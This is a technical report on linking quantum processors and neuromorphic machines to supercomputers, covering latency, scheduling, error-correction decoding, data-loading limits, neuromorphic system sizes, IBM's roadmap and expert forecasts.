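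1. The user submits one job that asks for classical nodes and the quantum processor. The scheduler holds it until both are available.
2. When the job starts, a plug-in marks the quantum processor as occupied and opens a connection. This takes about 4 seconds, once per job.
3. A node sends a circuit to the quantum server. On average, 55 milliseconds pass before the server schedules it.
4. The server adapts the circuit to the processor's current condition, and the processor runs it. The quantum step takes 4.07 seconds per circuit.
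5. The node calculates the energy and the new settings, in 0.47 seconds per round.
6. At the end, the plug-in closes the connection and releases the processor.

Farooqi and colleagues conclude that the connection adds no significant delay, and its 55 milliseconds are only about 1% of the quantum step. But 17 rounds took 35.7 minutes, nearly twice the sum of the average step times, so some of the waiting falls outside the steps they timed. The energy was still far from the right value after those rounds, and they estimate that the job would need hundreds. At this pace, 300 rounds would take more than ten hours. A laptop can solve the same problem almost instantly, because four qubits have only 16 amplitudes.

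### Scheduling and idle time

In each round of the Munich job, the quantum processor runs for about 65 seconds and the supercomputer for half a second, so the reserved supercomputer nodes are idle more than 99% of the time. This matters little if the job reserves one node, but it would be very wasteful if the job reserved thousands.

Suppose each round of a job needs 10 minutes on 100 nodes and then 5 minutes on the quantum processor. Eight rounds take two hours, so the job reserves 200 node-hours and wastes 67 of them because the nodes are idle while the quantum processor runs. The table shows what happens if a second, identical job alternates with the first.

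| Arrangement | Nodes idle | Quantum processor idle |
|---|---|---|
| One job on 100 nodes | 33% | 67% |
| Two jobs alternate on the same 100 nodes | 0% | 50% |
| Two jobs alternate on 200 nodes, with 5 minutes of classical work each | 0% | 0% |

The last row describes the approach on Fugaku. It assumes that doubling the number of nodes halves the run time, but Shirakawa and colleagues reached only 60% to 70% of the ideal speed at their largest node counts. It also requires two jobs with steps of predictable length.

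A program could instead release its nodes during every quantum step, but it would then have to queue for them again. Similarly, jobs that use a quantum computer over the cloud may wait in both the supercomputer's queue and the provider's. *EFaaS* (2026) gives the example of an algorithm with 5,000 rounds, where a 30-second wait per round would add more than 40 hours to a run that should take minutes.

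The Munich software reduces waiting by giving the scheduler information on how busy the quantum processor is and when it will be under calibration. The scheduler can then delay a job that would stall immediately and give its nodes to other users in the meantime. However, the scheduler decides on the classical nodes first and checks the quantum processor afterwards. Farooqi and colleagues acknowledge that under heavy load one machine may still sit idle while waiting for the other. Better scheduling can recover much of this idle time, particularly at centres with many quantum jobs to interleave.

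### Cloud, shared network or direct link

*Hardware-level Interfaces for Hybrid Quantum-Classical Computing Systems* (Rallis, Liliopoulos et al., 2025) describes ways to combine the two kinds of computer, ranging from a remote quantum computer with a web interface to a quantum processor inside the supercomputer's own nodes. Most centres today are in between, with separate machines that exchange data over a network.

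How much the delay matters depends on how long each quantum step takes. A step of 1,000 runs, each lasting 10 microseconds, takes 10 milliseconds. The last column below shows the total time for 5,000 such steps, with one exchange after each and no queue.

| Connection | Delay per exchange | Where the figure comes from | 5,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud, D-Wave annealer | 340 ms | Measured, as the Oak Ridge team reported | 29 minutes |
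| Cloud | 50 ms | Assumed in a model | 5 minutes |
| Shared site, Munich | 55 ms | Measured, including software | 5.4 minutes |
| Local network | 1 ms | Assumed in a model | 55 seconds |
| Direct link to a GPU | 0.004 ms | Measured without a quantum processor | 50 seconds |

The two assumed delays come from a model described in *A Survey on Integrating Quantum Computers into High Performance Computing Systems* (2025). Like the table, the model shows that moving from the cloud to a local network saves a lot of time, but putting both machines on one chip, with a delay of 25 microseconds, saves little more. The survey in *Advantages of Co-locating Quantum-HPC Platforms* (August 2025) found no measured delays for any existing joint platform.

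The delay at Munich is 55 milliseconds, as long as the model assumes for the cloud, although the quantum processor and the supercomputer are on the same site. A signal can travel through 100 kilometres of optical fibre and back in a millisecond, so nearly all of that time must come from software. Engineers can reduce the delay, but users of today's machines would hardly notice, because the quantum steps take seconds.

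Direct links instead help control the quantum processor while a circuit is running. Nvidia's version, NVQLink, connects a GPU to the electronics that send pulses to the qubits. *Platform Architecture for Tight Coupling of High-Performance Computing with Quantum Processors* (Caldwell, Khazraee and colleagues, 2025) describes how the control electronics send small packets over ordinary Ethernet cable to a network card, which writes them straight into the GPU's memory. The GPU sends its answer back the same way, and the server's main processor takes no part. The system does not resend lost packets, because a late packet would upset the timing of those behind it.

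In one test, a programmable chip sent packets to the GPU, which returned them unchanged. The round trip took 3.84 microseconds on average and never more than 3.96 once the system had warmed up. The GPU did no decoding, and there were no qubits. *Quantum Data Processing Unit for Neutral-Atom Quantum Computers* (2026) reports a November 2026 test on a small Nvidia desktop computer, with results less favourable to the GPU. The typical round trip took 2.74 microseconds through the main processor and 6.40 through the GPU. The slowest 1% of round trips took at least 3.03 microseconds through the main processor and at least 245 through the GPU.

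### Decoding at the speed of the quantum processor

The Fugaku and Munich calculations used uncorrected qubits. An error-corrected computer also needs a decoder to track the errors throughout the calculation.

In the most studied codes, a chain of errors changes the checks at its two ends, so the decoder's task is to pair up the changed checks. Suppose that checks 3, 4, 9 and 11 along a line have changed. Pairing 3 with 4 and 9 with 11 requires three errors. Pairing 3 with 9 and 4 with 11 requires 13, which is about 10³⁰ times less likely if each error has a probability of one in a thousand. Real decoders must do this across a surface and over time, with imperfect checks. Tomašev and colleagues note that finding the best answer is in general NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, so decoders use approximations.

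A decoder has to keep up with the data. Before the computer can finish a T gate, the kind of gate that makes a quantum advantage possible, it needs the decoder's verdict on everything so far. While it waits, it must keep running checks, which produce more data. Suppose the checks produce a round of data every microsecond, the decoder takes 1.1 microseconds per round, and the program reaches a T gate after every 1,000 rounds of its own work. The total time after k gates is

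11 × (1.1ᵏ − 1) milliseconds

The first gate takes 1.1 milliseconds instead of 1. The first 100 gates take two and a half minutes instead of a tenth of a second, and the first 200 take 24 days. Useful programs may need 100,000 T gates or more.

Engineers can solve this problem by dividing the stream of checks into blocks that overlap in space and time, and decoding the blocks at once on many processors. Caldwell and colleagues estimate that a conventional decoder for 100 logical qubits would need about 200 teraflops (2 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second) for a program a million steps deep. A neural network with 25 million parameters would need about 50 teraflops per logical qubit, or 5 petaflops for 100. A tenfold margin for other control tasks raises this to 50 petaflops, which about 50 H100s could supply at full speed in the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use.

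The second requirement is a short reaction time, the delay between the last check and the action that depends on it. Extra processors help less here, since the signal must still travel to the decoder and back and the last block must still be decoded. The longer the logical qubit waits, the more likely it is to fail. On Google's Willow chip, a round of checks took 1.1 microseconds and the logical error rate was 772 per million rounds. At that rate, a delay of 2.74 microseconds would add an error probability of about 0.2%, and one of 245 microseconds would add 16%. Larger codes would lower both figures, but the average delay is still a poor guide because slow replies add much more error.

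Reaction time also limits speed. A program with a million T gates in sequence would spend 10 seconds waiting if each reaction took 10 microseconds. It would wait about 15 hours over a connection like Munich's, at 55 milliseconds per reaction. Machines made from ions or neutral atoms have much more time to react, because each round of checks takes around a millisecond or longer.

Neural decoders learn from examples of errors instead of following hand-written rules, so they can pick up patterns that a simple pairing rule misses, such as errors that tend to occur together on a particular chip. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaQubit decoded small and medium versions of the surface code, the most studied error-correcting code, with nearly the best possible accuracy, but it was too slow for a superconducting processor. Its successor, AlphaQubit 2, works on larger codes and takes less than a microsecond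 per round, according to Tomašev and colleagues, two of whom work at Google DeepMind. It also handles colour codes, which lacked decoders that were both fast and accurate.

This speed is a throughput, so the answer for a particular round can take longer to arrive. The surface-code version kept pace up to distance 11 on commercially available AI chips. In the earlier estimate for a useful learning task, a superconducting computer needed distance 41, which has about 14 times as many checks per round. Ion machines needed only distance 11 and took 5 milliseconds per round, so a decoder of this kind would have thousands of times longer to answer.

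As of October 2025, nobody had demonstrated decoding for about 100 logical qubits through a million operations (Caldwell et al.). Oak Ridge has installed a dedicated decoder from the British company Riverlane to test with its IQM machine (Buchs et al.).

### Moving data in and out

The iron–sulfur calculation moved little data between the quantum processor and Fugaku. Measuring 72 qubits 750,000 times produces 6.75 megabytes, while Fugaku's nodes had nearly five petabytes of memory combined. The input was also small, since a few hundred thousand numbers describe the interactions among 36 orbitals.

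*Crossing the 12,000-atom barrier with heterogeneous quantum-classical supercomputing* (2026) reports a calculation on proteins that used two Heron quantum processors. One fragment of the protein needed 100,000 measurements, which took 29 seconds, or 290 microseconds each. The H100 GPUs in one of the supercomputers read their memory at up to 4.02 terabytes per second. Machine learning on ordinary data usually needs far more input than this kind of calculation.

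If each of a Heron processor's 156 qubits receives a new 16-bit number in every run, the processor takes in 312 bytes per run. An error-corrected computer would load a 16-bit number by rotating a logical qubit, which takes roughly 50 T gates in a row. At 10 microseconds per gate, 100 logical qubits working in parallel would take in 200 bytes every 500 microseconds.

| Machine | Data taken in per second | Time for one terabyte |
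|---|---|---|
| H100 GPU reading its memory | 4.02 terabytes | 0.25 seconds |
| Heron, one number per qubit per run | 1.1 megabytes | 11 days |
| Error-corrected computer, 100 logical qubits | 0.4 megabytes | 29 days |

The rates differ by a factor of millions. More qubits and faster gates would narrow the gap, but a faster cable would not, because the limit is how fast gates can write numbers into a quantum state. Measurement also destroys the state, so the computer usually has to load the data again for every run. The proofs about data loading suggest that the best candidates for joint computing are problems with a short description and a short answer.

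### Cooling, calibration, software and staff

Superconducting qubits need a refrigerator. The one in Oak Ridge's Pathfinder cools in two stages, first to 4 kelvin and then, at the chip, to below 0.01 kelvin. Oak Ridge put the machine in a building designed for quantum research, with laboratories on the ground floor to reduce vibration. The supercomputing test system it works with is in another building. Neutral-atom and optical computers don't need the whole machine cooled this way, so they may be easier to place in an ordinary data centre.

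Qubit error rates also drift. Before sampling, Shirakawa's team measured the Heron chip's error rates and picked the 77 qubits with the best expected result. Decoders need current error rates too, because they make more mistakes with outdated ones. Buchs and colleagues write that quantum computers need frequent calibration and often staff on site. A supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs loses little when one fails, but a centre with a single quantum processor has none to use during repairs.

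Software is also difficult because manufacturers control their machines in different ways. Caldwell and colleagues count dozens of designs for the electronics that produce the pulses, most of them proprietary. A program written for one computer may therefore need changes before it runs on another. The Munich centre uses a common interface through which each manufacturer supplies its own driver, and its plug-ins work without changes to the scheduler. Oak Ridge is developing open software that should work on several manufacturers' machines, and can now test it on two real quantum computers.

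Quantum hardware also becomes outdated faster than ordinary processors. By the time RIKEN announced its second Quantinuum machine, the company had released the larger Helios. Centres can limit this risk by renting quantum computers over the cloud, but jobs then face longer delays and a second queue.

### What faster links and better software cannot change

Shorter queues, faster software and common interfaces would help, but some delays come from the qubits themselves. A superconducting processor needs about a microsecond to check for errors, and measurement takes up much of that time. Ion machines are slower, mainly because they have to move and cool the ions. Engineers have made these steps faster, but a better connection to the supercomputer would not.

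Other limits come from the algorithm. The Munich job estimates an energy by averaging random measurements, and the error falls only with the square root of the number of measurements. If the measured energy varies by about 1 hartree from one run to the next, reaching an accuracy of 0.0016 hartree takes about 390,000 runs, or two minutes at 290 microseconds each. In a larger molecule where it varies by 100 hartrees, the same accuracy would take 3.9 billion runs, or 13 days for a single energy. A different algorithm, amplitude estimation, needs far fewer steps but must run them in one long, nearly error-free circuit.

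The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose a model training on 10,000 GPUs needed 1,000 measurements from a quantum processor in every step. At 290 microseconds per measurement, the GPUs would wait 0.29 seconds per step even with an instant connection, which adds up to 48 minutes of GPU time across all 10,000. The quantum result would have to be worth more than that GPU time, unless the programmers could give the GPUs other work during the wait, as the Fugaku team did with its processors.

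## Large neuromorphic systems and their links to supercomputers

The largest neuromorphic machines have hundreds or thousands of chips, yet most run their own jobs and exchange no data with a supercomputer while they work. The quantum processors at supercomputing centres are small by comparison, but a few centres already use them together with a supercomputer on the same calculation.

### The largest machines

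Intel built Hala Point from 1,152 of its Loihi 2 chips, and Sandia National Laboratories in the United States received it in early 2024. Most of the other large machines use SpiNNaker2, a chip from TU Dresden in Germany and the University of Manchester. Each SpiNNaker2 chip simulates neurons in software on 152 small processors of a type common in phones. SpiNNcloud, a company that grew out of TU Dresden, sells the machines.

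| Machine | Chips | Neurons | Synapses | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNcloud, TU Dresden | 35,000 SpiNNaker2 | 5 billion | 5 trillion | – |
| Darwin Monkey, Zhejiang University, China | 960 Darwin3 | over 2 billion | over 100 billion | about 2,000 W |
| Hala Point, Sandia | 1,152 Loihi 2 | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | up to 2,600 W |
| Leipzig University | about 4,300 SpiNNaker2 | 650 million | 650 billion | – |
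| THOR, University of Texas at San Antonio | about 2,600 SpiNNaker2 | 393 million | 390 billion | – |
| Braunfels, Sandia | 1,152 SpiNNaker2 | 175 million | 175 billion | – |

The Hala Point figures come from Intel. The Darwin Monkey figures come from Zhejiang University, except for the synapse count, which comes from insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025). The synapse totals for SpiNNaker2 are calculated from the 152 million synapses per chip given in *Neuromorphic hardware for sustainable AI data centers* (Vogginger, Rostami and colleagues, 2024). The SpiNNaker2 announcements don't include power use in watts. Grimm (2025), in *Inspired by the brain*, reports that the Leipzig machine needs about 18 times less power than standard high-performance computers, but doesn't specify which computers or what workloads.

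The operators have described few finished calculations. Sandia National Laboratories' *Advancing neuromorphic computing at the Neural Exploration and Research Lab* describes a Loihi 2 simulation of a fruit fly's whole brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. It ran more than 100 times faster than a simulation on conventional hardware, and the speedup was largest when few neurons were active. The simulation needed only 12 chips, about 1% of the number in Hala Point.

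On Braunfels, Sandia's researchers began with random walks that calculate how heat flows through an object. To find the temperature at one point, the program releases many imaginary walkers there, lets each wander until it reaches the object's surface, and averages the temperatures where they arrive. If a rod is at 0 degrees at one end and 100 at the other, a walker that starts a quarter of the way from the cold end has a one-in-four chance of reaching the hot end first, so the temperature there is 25 degrees. With 10,000 walkers, the typical error is about 0.4 degrees. Because the walkers are independent, thousands of small processors can each handle a few.

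The Leipzig machine started operating in October 2025 and will mainly be used to search for new drugs. Jens Meiler, who leads that research, hopes for a 10,000-fold speedup once the team has adapted its programs to the hardware. TU Dresden's *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (2025) reports that the university's own machine started in April 2025. It describes possible uses in smart cities and self-driving cars but no completed work.

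Zhejiang University has run a "brain-inspired" version of the Chinese language model DeepSeek on Darwin Monkey, as well as simulations of worm, zebrafish, mouse and macaque brains at various sizes. Its announcement doesn't give the speed or accuracy of any of them. Each of the machine's 15 servers has 64 chips on a single silicon wafer, which shortens the connections between the chips. The university's previous machine, Darwin Mouse (2020), had about 100 million neurons.

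THOR, funded by the US National Science Foundation, is meant to give researchers access to a large neuromorphic system, which few laboratories own. It opened in February 2026 (KSAT, *First public AI hub launches at UT San Antonio*, 2026), but its pilot systems were still starting up in July, according to Schuman's interview with SC26. Access is free, users wait in a queue, and UT San Antonio expects about 50 people to be able to use the system at once. THOR will also offer BrainScaleS, an analog system that Heidelberg University (2025) is contributing.

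### What the headline numbers measure

Hala Point and Braunfels have the same number of chips, but Hala Point has 6.6 times as many neurons, while Braunfels has more synapses. The difference comes mainly from how the makers count. eeNews Europe's *World’s largest neuromorphic supercomputer aims at 10bn neurons* explains that the SpiNNaker2 totals allow 1,000 neurons per processor. At that rate, Leipzig's 650,000 processors would hold about 650 million neurons. Silicon Saxony's *SpiNNcloud Expands in Germany with Leipzig University AI and HPC System* (2025) mentions 10.5 billion neurons in its report on the Leipzig order, but that is about the size of the largest machine SpiNNcloud sells.

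Real networks rarely use all the neurons on a neuromorphic chip, because they run out of room for connections first. The fruit fly's brain has about a seventh as many neurons as one Loihi 2 chip can hold and less than half as many synapses, but simulating it took 12 chips because its connections are irregular and each core has limited memory for its neurons' inputs and outputs. Darwin Monkey averages about 50 synapses per neuron, compared with about 360 in the fly and thousands in a primate. GPT-3 would also rank far below any of these machines by neuron count, because its 175 billion weights connect fewer than 5 million units in its feed-forward layers.

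Synapse counts can also be misleading. Vogginger and colleagues report that each Loihi 2 core has 192 kilobytes of memory, which adds up to 27 gigabytes across Hala Point's 140,544 cores, compared with 80 gigabytes on a single H100 GPU. If all 128 billion synapses were in use, each would have less than two bits. With 8-bit weights, the machine could hold at most 27 billion weights, and fewer once the neurons' own data was stored in the same memory.

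Intel's main claim about AI is that Hala Point can perform 20 quadrillion operations a second, with an efficiency above 15 trillion operations per second per watt. But Intel also gives the machine's limit as about 380 trillion synaptic operations a second, so the larger figure must include operations that the chips skipped. The test conditions in the small print support this. Nine out of ten connections in the test network had been removed and only a tenth of its neurons were active, so the chips performed about one in 100 of the operations that a full network would need. The network processed random noise and had 30 million neurons, under 3% of the machine's advertised number.

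Hala Point performs about 0.15 trillion operations per second per watt, not counting the operations it skips. An H100's rated peak is about 2.8 trillion, but a GPU generally performs the operations that Hala Point skips. By these figures, Hala Point uses less energy only if a network needs fewer than about 5% of its possible operations. GPUs seldom reach their rated peak, so the real threshold is probably higher.

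### What supercomputers do for neuromorphic machines

Supercomputers mostly help neuromorphic machines by training their networks beforehand, because surrogate-gradient training runs on GPUs. In March 2026 the telecoms company Ericsson and the Jülich research centre in Germany announced a project of this kind, according to NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like*. Jülich's supercomputer JUPITER will train and test AI models for mobile networks, and the partners want to run some of them at radio stations with low-energy neuromorphic methods. The supercomputer is no longer needed once the weights are on the small chips.

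Researchers also use supercomputers to simulate neuromorphic chips that have not been built, as Schuman did on Summit and Frontier. A laptop can simulate small designs, but a network of a billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each, at 8 bytes per synapse, needs 8 terabytes of memory, as much as 100 H100 GPUs have.

A third use is to run the same network on both kinds of machine and compare the results. Singh, Linssen and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying von-Neumann HPC and Neuromorphic Acceleration via the EBRAINS Research Infrastructure*, did this from a single web notebook on EBRAINS, a European computing service for brain research:

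1. The researchers described a network of excitatory and inhibitory neurons in PyNN, a programming interface for spiking networks.
2. The notebook sent the description to two supercomputers, in Germany and Italy, and to SpiNNaker-1, the predecessor of SpiNNaker2. One login covered all three.
3. Each machine ran the network as a separate job. Switching to SpiNNaker took a one-line change to the network script and a different submission command.
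4. The recorded spikes came back to the notebook, where the same code analysed them.

The firing rates on the two supercomputers agreed apart from random variation. The team did not claim a numerical match with SpiNNaker. The notebook controlled all the machines, but they never worked on the same run or exchanged data.

### Spikes and numbers

Supercomputers store numbers, while many neuromorphic chips receive and send spikes, so data must be converted in both directions. With rate coding and evenly spaced spikes, 100 steps can convey a number to within 1%. At 1 millisecond per step, that takes a tenth of a second, during which a GPU could read hundreds of gigabytes. If the spikes come at random, the same accuracy takes 2,500 steps, or 2.5 seconds.

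Chips such as Loihi 2 avoid most of this delay because their spikes can carry whole numbers. Event cameras avoid it by producing spikes directly, but Kudithipudi and colleagues point out that most commercial sensors don't produce spikes. The ordinary processors that do the translation also use power, so Vogginger and colleagues recommend that energy tests include the host computers and the programmable chips that often sit between them and the neuromorphic hardware.

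Supercomputers and SpiNNaker-1 can both simulate spikes, but they use different numerical precision and time steps. Singh and colleagues' supercomputer runs used 64-bit arithmetic and steps of 0.1 milliseconds. SpiNNaker-1 uses steps of 1 millisecond and stores fractions in units of 1/32,768, so a leak factor of 0.9 becomes 0.899994. Two spikes that arrive at 3.2 and 3.8 milliseconds are separate events on the supercomputer but fall in the same step on SpiNNaker-1. In a network where each spike affects many others, these small differences soon change which neurons fire and when, although the average rates may stay similar. Scientists who move a simulation between machines can therefore compare its statistics but not its individual spikes.

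### Clocks and bandwidth

Unlike GPU programs, many neuromorphic machines do not wait for late data. SpiNNaker-1 normally updates its neurons every millisecond whether or not a reply has arrived from elsewhere. BrainScaleS has no time steps, because its circuits behave like neurons that run about 1,000 times faster than real ones. If a supercomputer took 55 milliseconds to answer, as the quantum server at Munich did, 55 seconds would pass in the network simulated on BrainScaleS. Loihi chips are easier to connect because all their cores finish one step before any starts the next, so the whole machine can safely wait for a slow reply, although waiting removes the speed advantage.

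Real-time operation also limits how large these systems can be. SpiNNcloud sells machines of up to 10 million processors because larger ones have trouble delivering every spike on time, according to eeNews Europe.

Bandwidth is a separate problem. Hala Point's cores can read their own memory at a combined 16 petabytes a second, but its chips exchange only 5 terabytes a second, about 3,200 times less. Links to host computers are usually slower still, and Vogginger and colleagues found that most large neuromorphic systems use Ethernet for them. If a billion neurons each fired 10 times a second and each spike took 4 bytes to report, the machine would produce 40 gigabytes of spike data a second. A 10-gigabit Ethernet line carries 1.25 gigabytes a second, so it could carry only about 3% of the spikes.

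Splitting a neural network between the two machines would be harder. If GPUs handled the attention steps of a 32-layer language model and a neuromorphic machine did the rest, each new token would cross between them 64 times. At 1 millisecond per crossing, the local-network delay assumed in the previous section, the crossings would add 64 milliseconds per token. In IBM's test, an H100 running a small model generated a whole token in 2.5 milliseconds. The two machines can work together more easily if each does a complete task and passes on a short result, such as the average temperature from the random walks.

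### Programming both machines

Each neuromorphic chip usually has its own programming tools, and Vogginger and colleagues list more than ten for 15 systems. Three projects try to bridge the gap, each covering a different part of the problem:

- PyNN describes a whole experiment, including the network, its inputs and what to record. It works across machines only for standard types of neuron.
- NESTML describes the behaviour of a single neuron or synapse. Its compiler then produces code for a supercomputer or for SpiNNaker, so a researcher need not write a new neuron model twice.
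- NIR, the Neuromorphic Intermediate Representation, is a common format for exchanging the structure of a network between tools.

Singh and colleagues suggest combining NIR and NESTML in future. Their main practical difficulty was keeping software versions the same. The notebook used a release from 2025, the German supercomputer one from 2024 and the Italian one from 2023, and the same script gave different numerical results depending on where it ran. They solved this on the supercomputers by packaging the simulator with everything it needs in a container, a file that runs the same way on different machines. Versions on the neuromorphic side still have to be matched by hand.

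Kudithipudi and colleagues list other things that neuromorphic software lacks, including tools that prepare large models for everyday use and a widely accepted equivalent of ONNX, the format that lets AI models move between mainstream frameworks. Schuman says very few neuromorphic researchers work on programming languages and compilers, and has asked supercomputing specialists to help because they already know how to program thousands of processors at once.

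### Few workloads large enough

Most of these obstacles have engineering solutions, but the benefit has to justify their cost. If a tenth of a supercomputer job's energy goes to work that suits neuromorphic chips, and the chips do that work with a tenth of the energy, the job uses 9% less energy, before counting the link and the extra host computers. Vogginger and colleagues add that making an additional device may cause more carbon emissions than its use avoids, so a centre would have to keep the device busy.

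GPUs also do best in busy centres, where they can process many inputs at once. In the six comparisons that Vogginger and colleagues collected, neuromorphic chips used 3 to 150 times less energy per input than GPUs, but the GPUs processed one input at a time. With many inputs at once, a GPU's energy per input falls, while a neuromorphic chip's generally stays the same. Neuromorphic chips suit steady streams of sensor data, which are often better processed beside the camera or microphone than sent to a supercomputer.

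Scientific calculations such as random walks are a better reason to link neuromorphic systems to supercomputers, because they take in little data and return short answers. But neuromorphic hardware has no proven advantage on an important problem comparable to Shor's algorithm in quantum computing, and Kudithipudi and colleagues think this has almost certainly reduced investment. They also note that AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, needed only two GPUs. A similar breakthrough in neuromorphic computing could come from a small machine, and large ones would follow.

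### Neuromorphic modules in supercomputers

The idea of pairing neuromorphic systems with supercomputers dates back to at least 2015, when *Porting HTM Models to the Heidelberg Neuromorphic Computing Platform* described a system that combined an ordinary computing cluster with wafers of analog neurons. By 2024, operators had put at least five kinds of neuromorphic system into standard data-centre racks, so Vogginger and colleagues conclude that physical installation is not the problem.

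The most developed proposal for adding neuromorphic hardware to a large supercomputer comes from Jülich, which designs its machines as sets of modules with different kinds of hardware, so that each part of a program can run on the module that suits it. One of these machines is JUPITER, whose GPU module ranked fourth in the world in 2025. A diagram in slides from Forschungszentrum Jülich includes neuromorphic and quantum modules in JUPITER's architecture and separates the core project from "future modules". A later diagram, in slides published by Teratec (2025), also includes a neuromorphic module. These diagrams are plans and don't show that JUPITER has a working neuromorphic module.

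Other projects are at a similar stage. Leipzig University intends to integrate its SpiNNaker2 machine into an AI computing centre that is still under construction. TU Dresden offers researchers access to both its machine and conventional supercomputers, but as separate systems. In Britain, STFC's *New UK centre to fast-track brain-inspired computing for AI* announces a centre at Aston University and the Hartree Centre (a national computing laboratory) that will explore combining neuromorphic technology with supercomputers.

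### Systems with all three kinds of processor

No installation is known to have run one workload across GPUs, a neuromorphic machine and a quantum processor, although a laboratory may have done so in a small, unpublicized test. The 2017 Oak Ridge study is still the best-known attempt to use all three approaches on one problem, but it simulated the neuromorphic part, and its machines exchanged no data.

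Jülich seems to be the closest to offering scientists GPUs, quantum computers and neuromorphic hardware. It has JUPITER's GPUs, and the Teratec slides describe a single software environment for reaching quantum machines from Pasqal, IQM, eleQtron and the German project QSolid. Jülich researchers also helped build the notebook that sends jobs to SpiNNaker. A scientist there could in principle use all three, but would have to access them through separate routes and move the results between them.

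Decoding for quantum error correction is one job that might justify a closer connection. Most checks give the same result from one round to the next, so the changes arrive as scattered events, much like spikes. GPUs could train a spiking decoder, and a neuromorphic chip could run it beside the quantum processor. Speed would be the difficulty. Intel says Hala Point can run up to 200 times faster than real time when partly loaded, which would shorten a 1-millisecond step to 5 microseconds. That is still longer than a superconducting processor's round of checks, but an ion machine's 5-millisecond rounds would leave time for 1,000 such steps.

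## Forecasts and arguments about the effect on general AI

Whether quantum or neuromorphic machines affect progress toward general AI depends partly on when useful ones arrive. Quantum companies publish their plans years in advance, researchers survey experts, and market analysts forecast sales. Some of these forecasts were for dates that have now passed.

### IBM's roadmap

IBM has long set target dates for its quantum processors. It unveiled a 433-qubit chip in 2022 and a 1,121-qubit chip in December 2023, both on schedule, but missed its next target. In May 2022 it had planned to link three chips called Kookaburra into a 4,158-qubit processor by 2025, according to insideHPC's *IBM Quantum Promises 4,000-Qubit Processor in 2025, Envisions 'Quantum-Centric Supercomputing'* (2022). IBM (2022) repeated the goal of more than 4,000 qubits that November.

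Two years later the plan had changed, and IBM (2024) described Kookaburra as an error-correction concept for 2025 and 2026. SiliconANGLE's *IBM unveils Loon and Nighthawk, next-generation processors for scalable, fault-tolerant quantum computing* (2025) reported that users instead got Nighthawk, which has 120 qubits. In November 2026 IBM (2026) announced a 520-qubit version and a plan to link two of them in 2027. Together they would have 1,040 qubits, a quarter of the number once planned for 2025.

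IBM has started to set targets for the number of gates a machine can run accurately, which is a better measure of its usefulness than the number of qubits. For 2026, IBM planned circuits of 7,500 gates on up to three linked 120-qubit modules. The current Nighthawk runs more than 7,500 operations on a single module. IBM has linked earlier Nighthawk chips, but the links transferred quantum states with 99.3% fidelity. Its target is 99.9%, which would mean one-seventh as many errors.

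The company also planned to demonstrate Kookaburra, a module that combines logic with quantum memory, in 2026. Xataka's *IBM prepara Kookaburra, el procesador cuántico* described an unveiling at IBM's November conference as very likely. IBM's press release from the conference's opening day covers Nighthawk but doesn't mention Kookaburra.

### Plans for error-corrected machines

The table compares plans for error-corrected quantum computers with an estimate of what scientists need. *Computer Science Challenges in Quantum Computing* (2026) gives the company targets for 2029 to 2033, except the one for Starling, IBM's 2029 machine, which comes from Network World's *IBM moves closer to fault-tolerant quantum computing with modular cryogenic systems*. *The NISQ Trap* (2026) gives the US Energy Department's targets, and *Blueprint for DOE Quantum Supercomputing* (2026) gives the estimate of need.

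| Plan | Year | Logical qubits | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Energy Department | 2028 | 150–250 | 100,000 hard gates |
| Quantinuum | 2029 | hundreds | millions of gates |
| IBM (Starling) | 2029 | 200 | 100 million gates |
| IonQ | 2030 | 80,000 | – |
| IBM | 2033 or later | 2,000 | 1 billion gates |
| Needed for significant science | – | several hundred or more | 1 billion or more hard gates |

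Hard gates, such as the T gate, use up magic states. The Energy Department wants an error rate of one in 100 million per hard gate. At that rate, a program of 100,000 hard gates would run without a fault 99.9% of the time, while a program of a billion would produce about ten errors. The 2028 machine would therefore perform only one ten-thousandth of the estimated number of operations needed, and its gates would also have to be more accurate.

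Two executive orders of June 2026 committed the department to a fault-tolerant and "scientifically relevant" quantum computer by 2028. *The NISQ Trap* warns that a machine could meet the engineering targets without doing useful science. The paper is harsher about today's uncorrected hardware, calling quantum advantage on such machines "the perpetual motion machine of theoretical physics" because theorists have repeatedly explained away claims of such an advantage within months.

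Current machines are far from these plans. The 70-qubit calculation by IBM and the University of Chicago, described in the section on quantum processors, is one of the largest with logical qubits. The team only detected errors and discarded faulty runs, although Rojas (2026) calls the qubits error-corrected in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*. A longer program would therefore leave fewer usable runs.

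In *Mind the gaps* (2025), the physicists Jens Eisert and John Preskill expect progress to be gradual. They estimate that today's quantum computers without error correction can run fewer than 10,000 two-qubit operations, and expect later machines to pass a million and then a billion. They think the early uses will be mainly scientific and that broader economic effects will follow.

### Expert surveys

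Most surveys ask when a quantum computer will break widely used encryption. That would require a large machine with good error correction, so the answers are also a rough guide to when demanding scientific or AI uses might become possible.

Some early forecasts were badly wrong. In December 2019, 73% of 305 security professionals expected quantum computers to crack current encryption within five years, according to Inside Quantum Technology's *73% of Cybersecurity Professionals Expect Quantum Computing to Crack Today’s Encryption* (2019). No quantum computer has come close to doing so. A more cautious 2018 report by specialists, summarised in the National Academies' *New cryptography must be developed and deployed now* (2018), put such a machine at least a decade away, and that forecast still stands.

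Michele Mosca and Marco Piani of the security company evolutionQ have surveyed quantum experts every year since 2019. They ask how likely it is that someone will build a machine that can factor a 2,048-bit number in under 24 hours. According to the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, the experts choose from seven probability ranges, the middle one being 30% to 70%. Averaging the low ends of the chosen ranges gives a pessimistic estimate, and averaging the high ends gives an optimistic one.

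The table combines the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023 Executive Summary*, Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (2024), and their *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*. The panel sizes come from Ivezic's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026), a commentary on the latest survey.

| Survey | Experts | Within 5 years, optimistic | Within 10 years |
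|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | 6% | 27% (optimistic) |
| 2023 | 37 | 11% | 31% (optimistic) |
| 2024 | 32 | 14% | 19–34% |
| 2025 | 26 | – | 28–49% |

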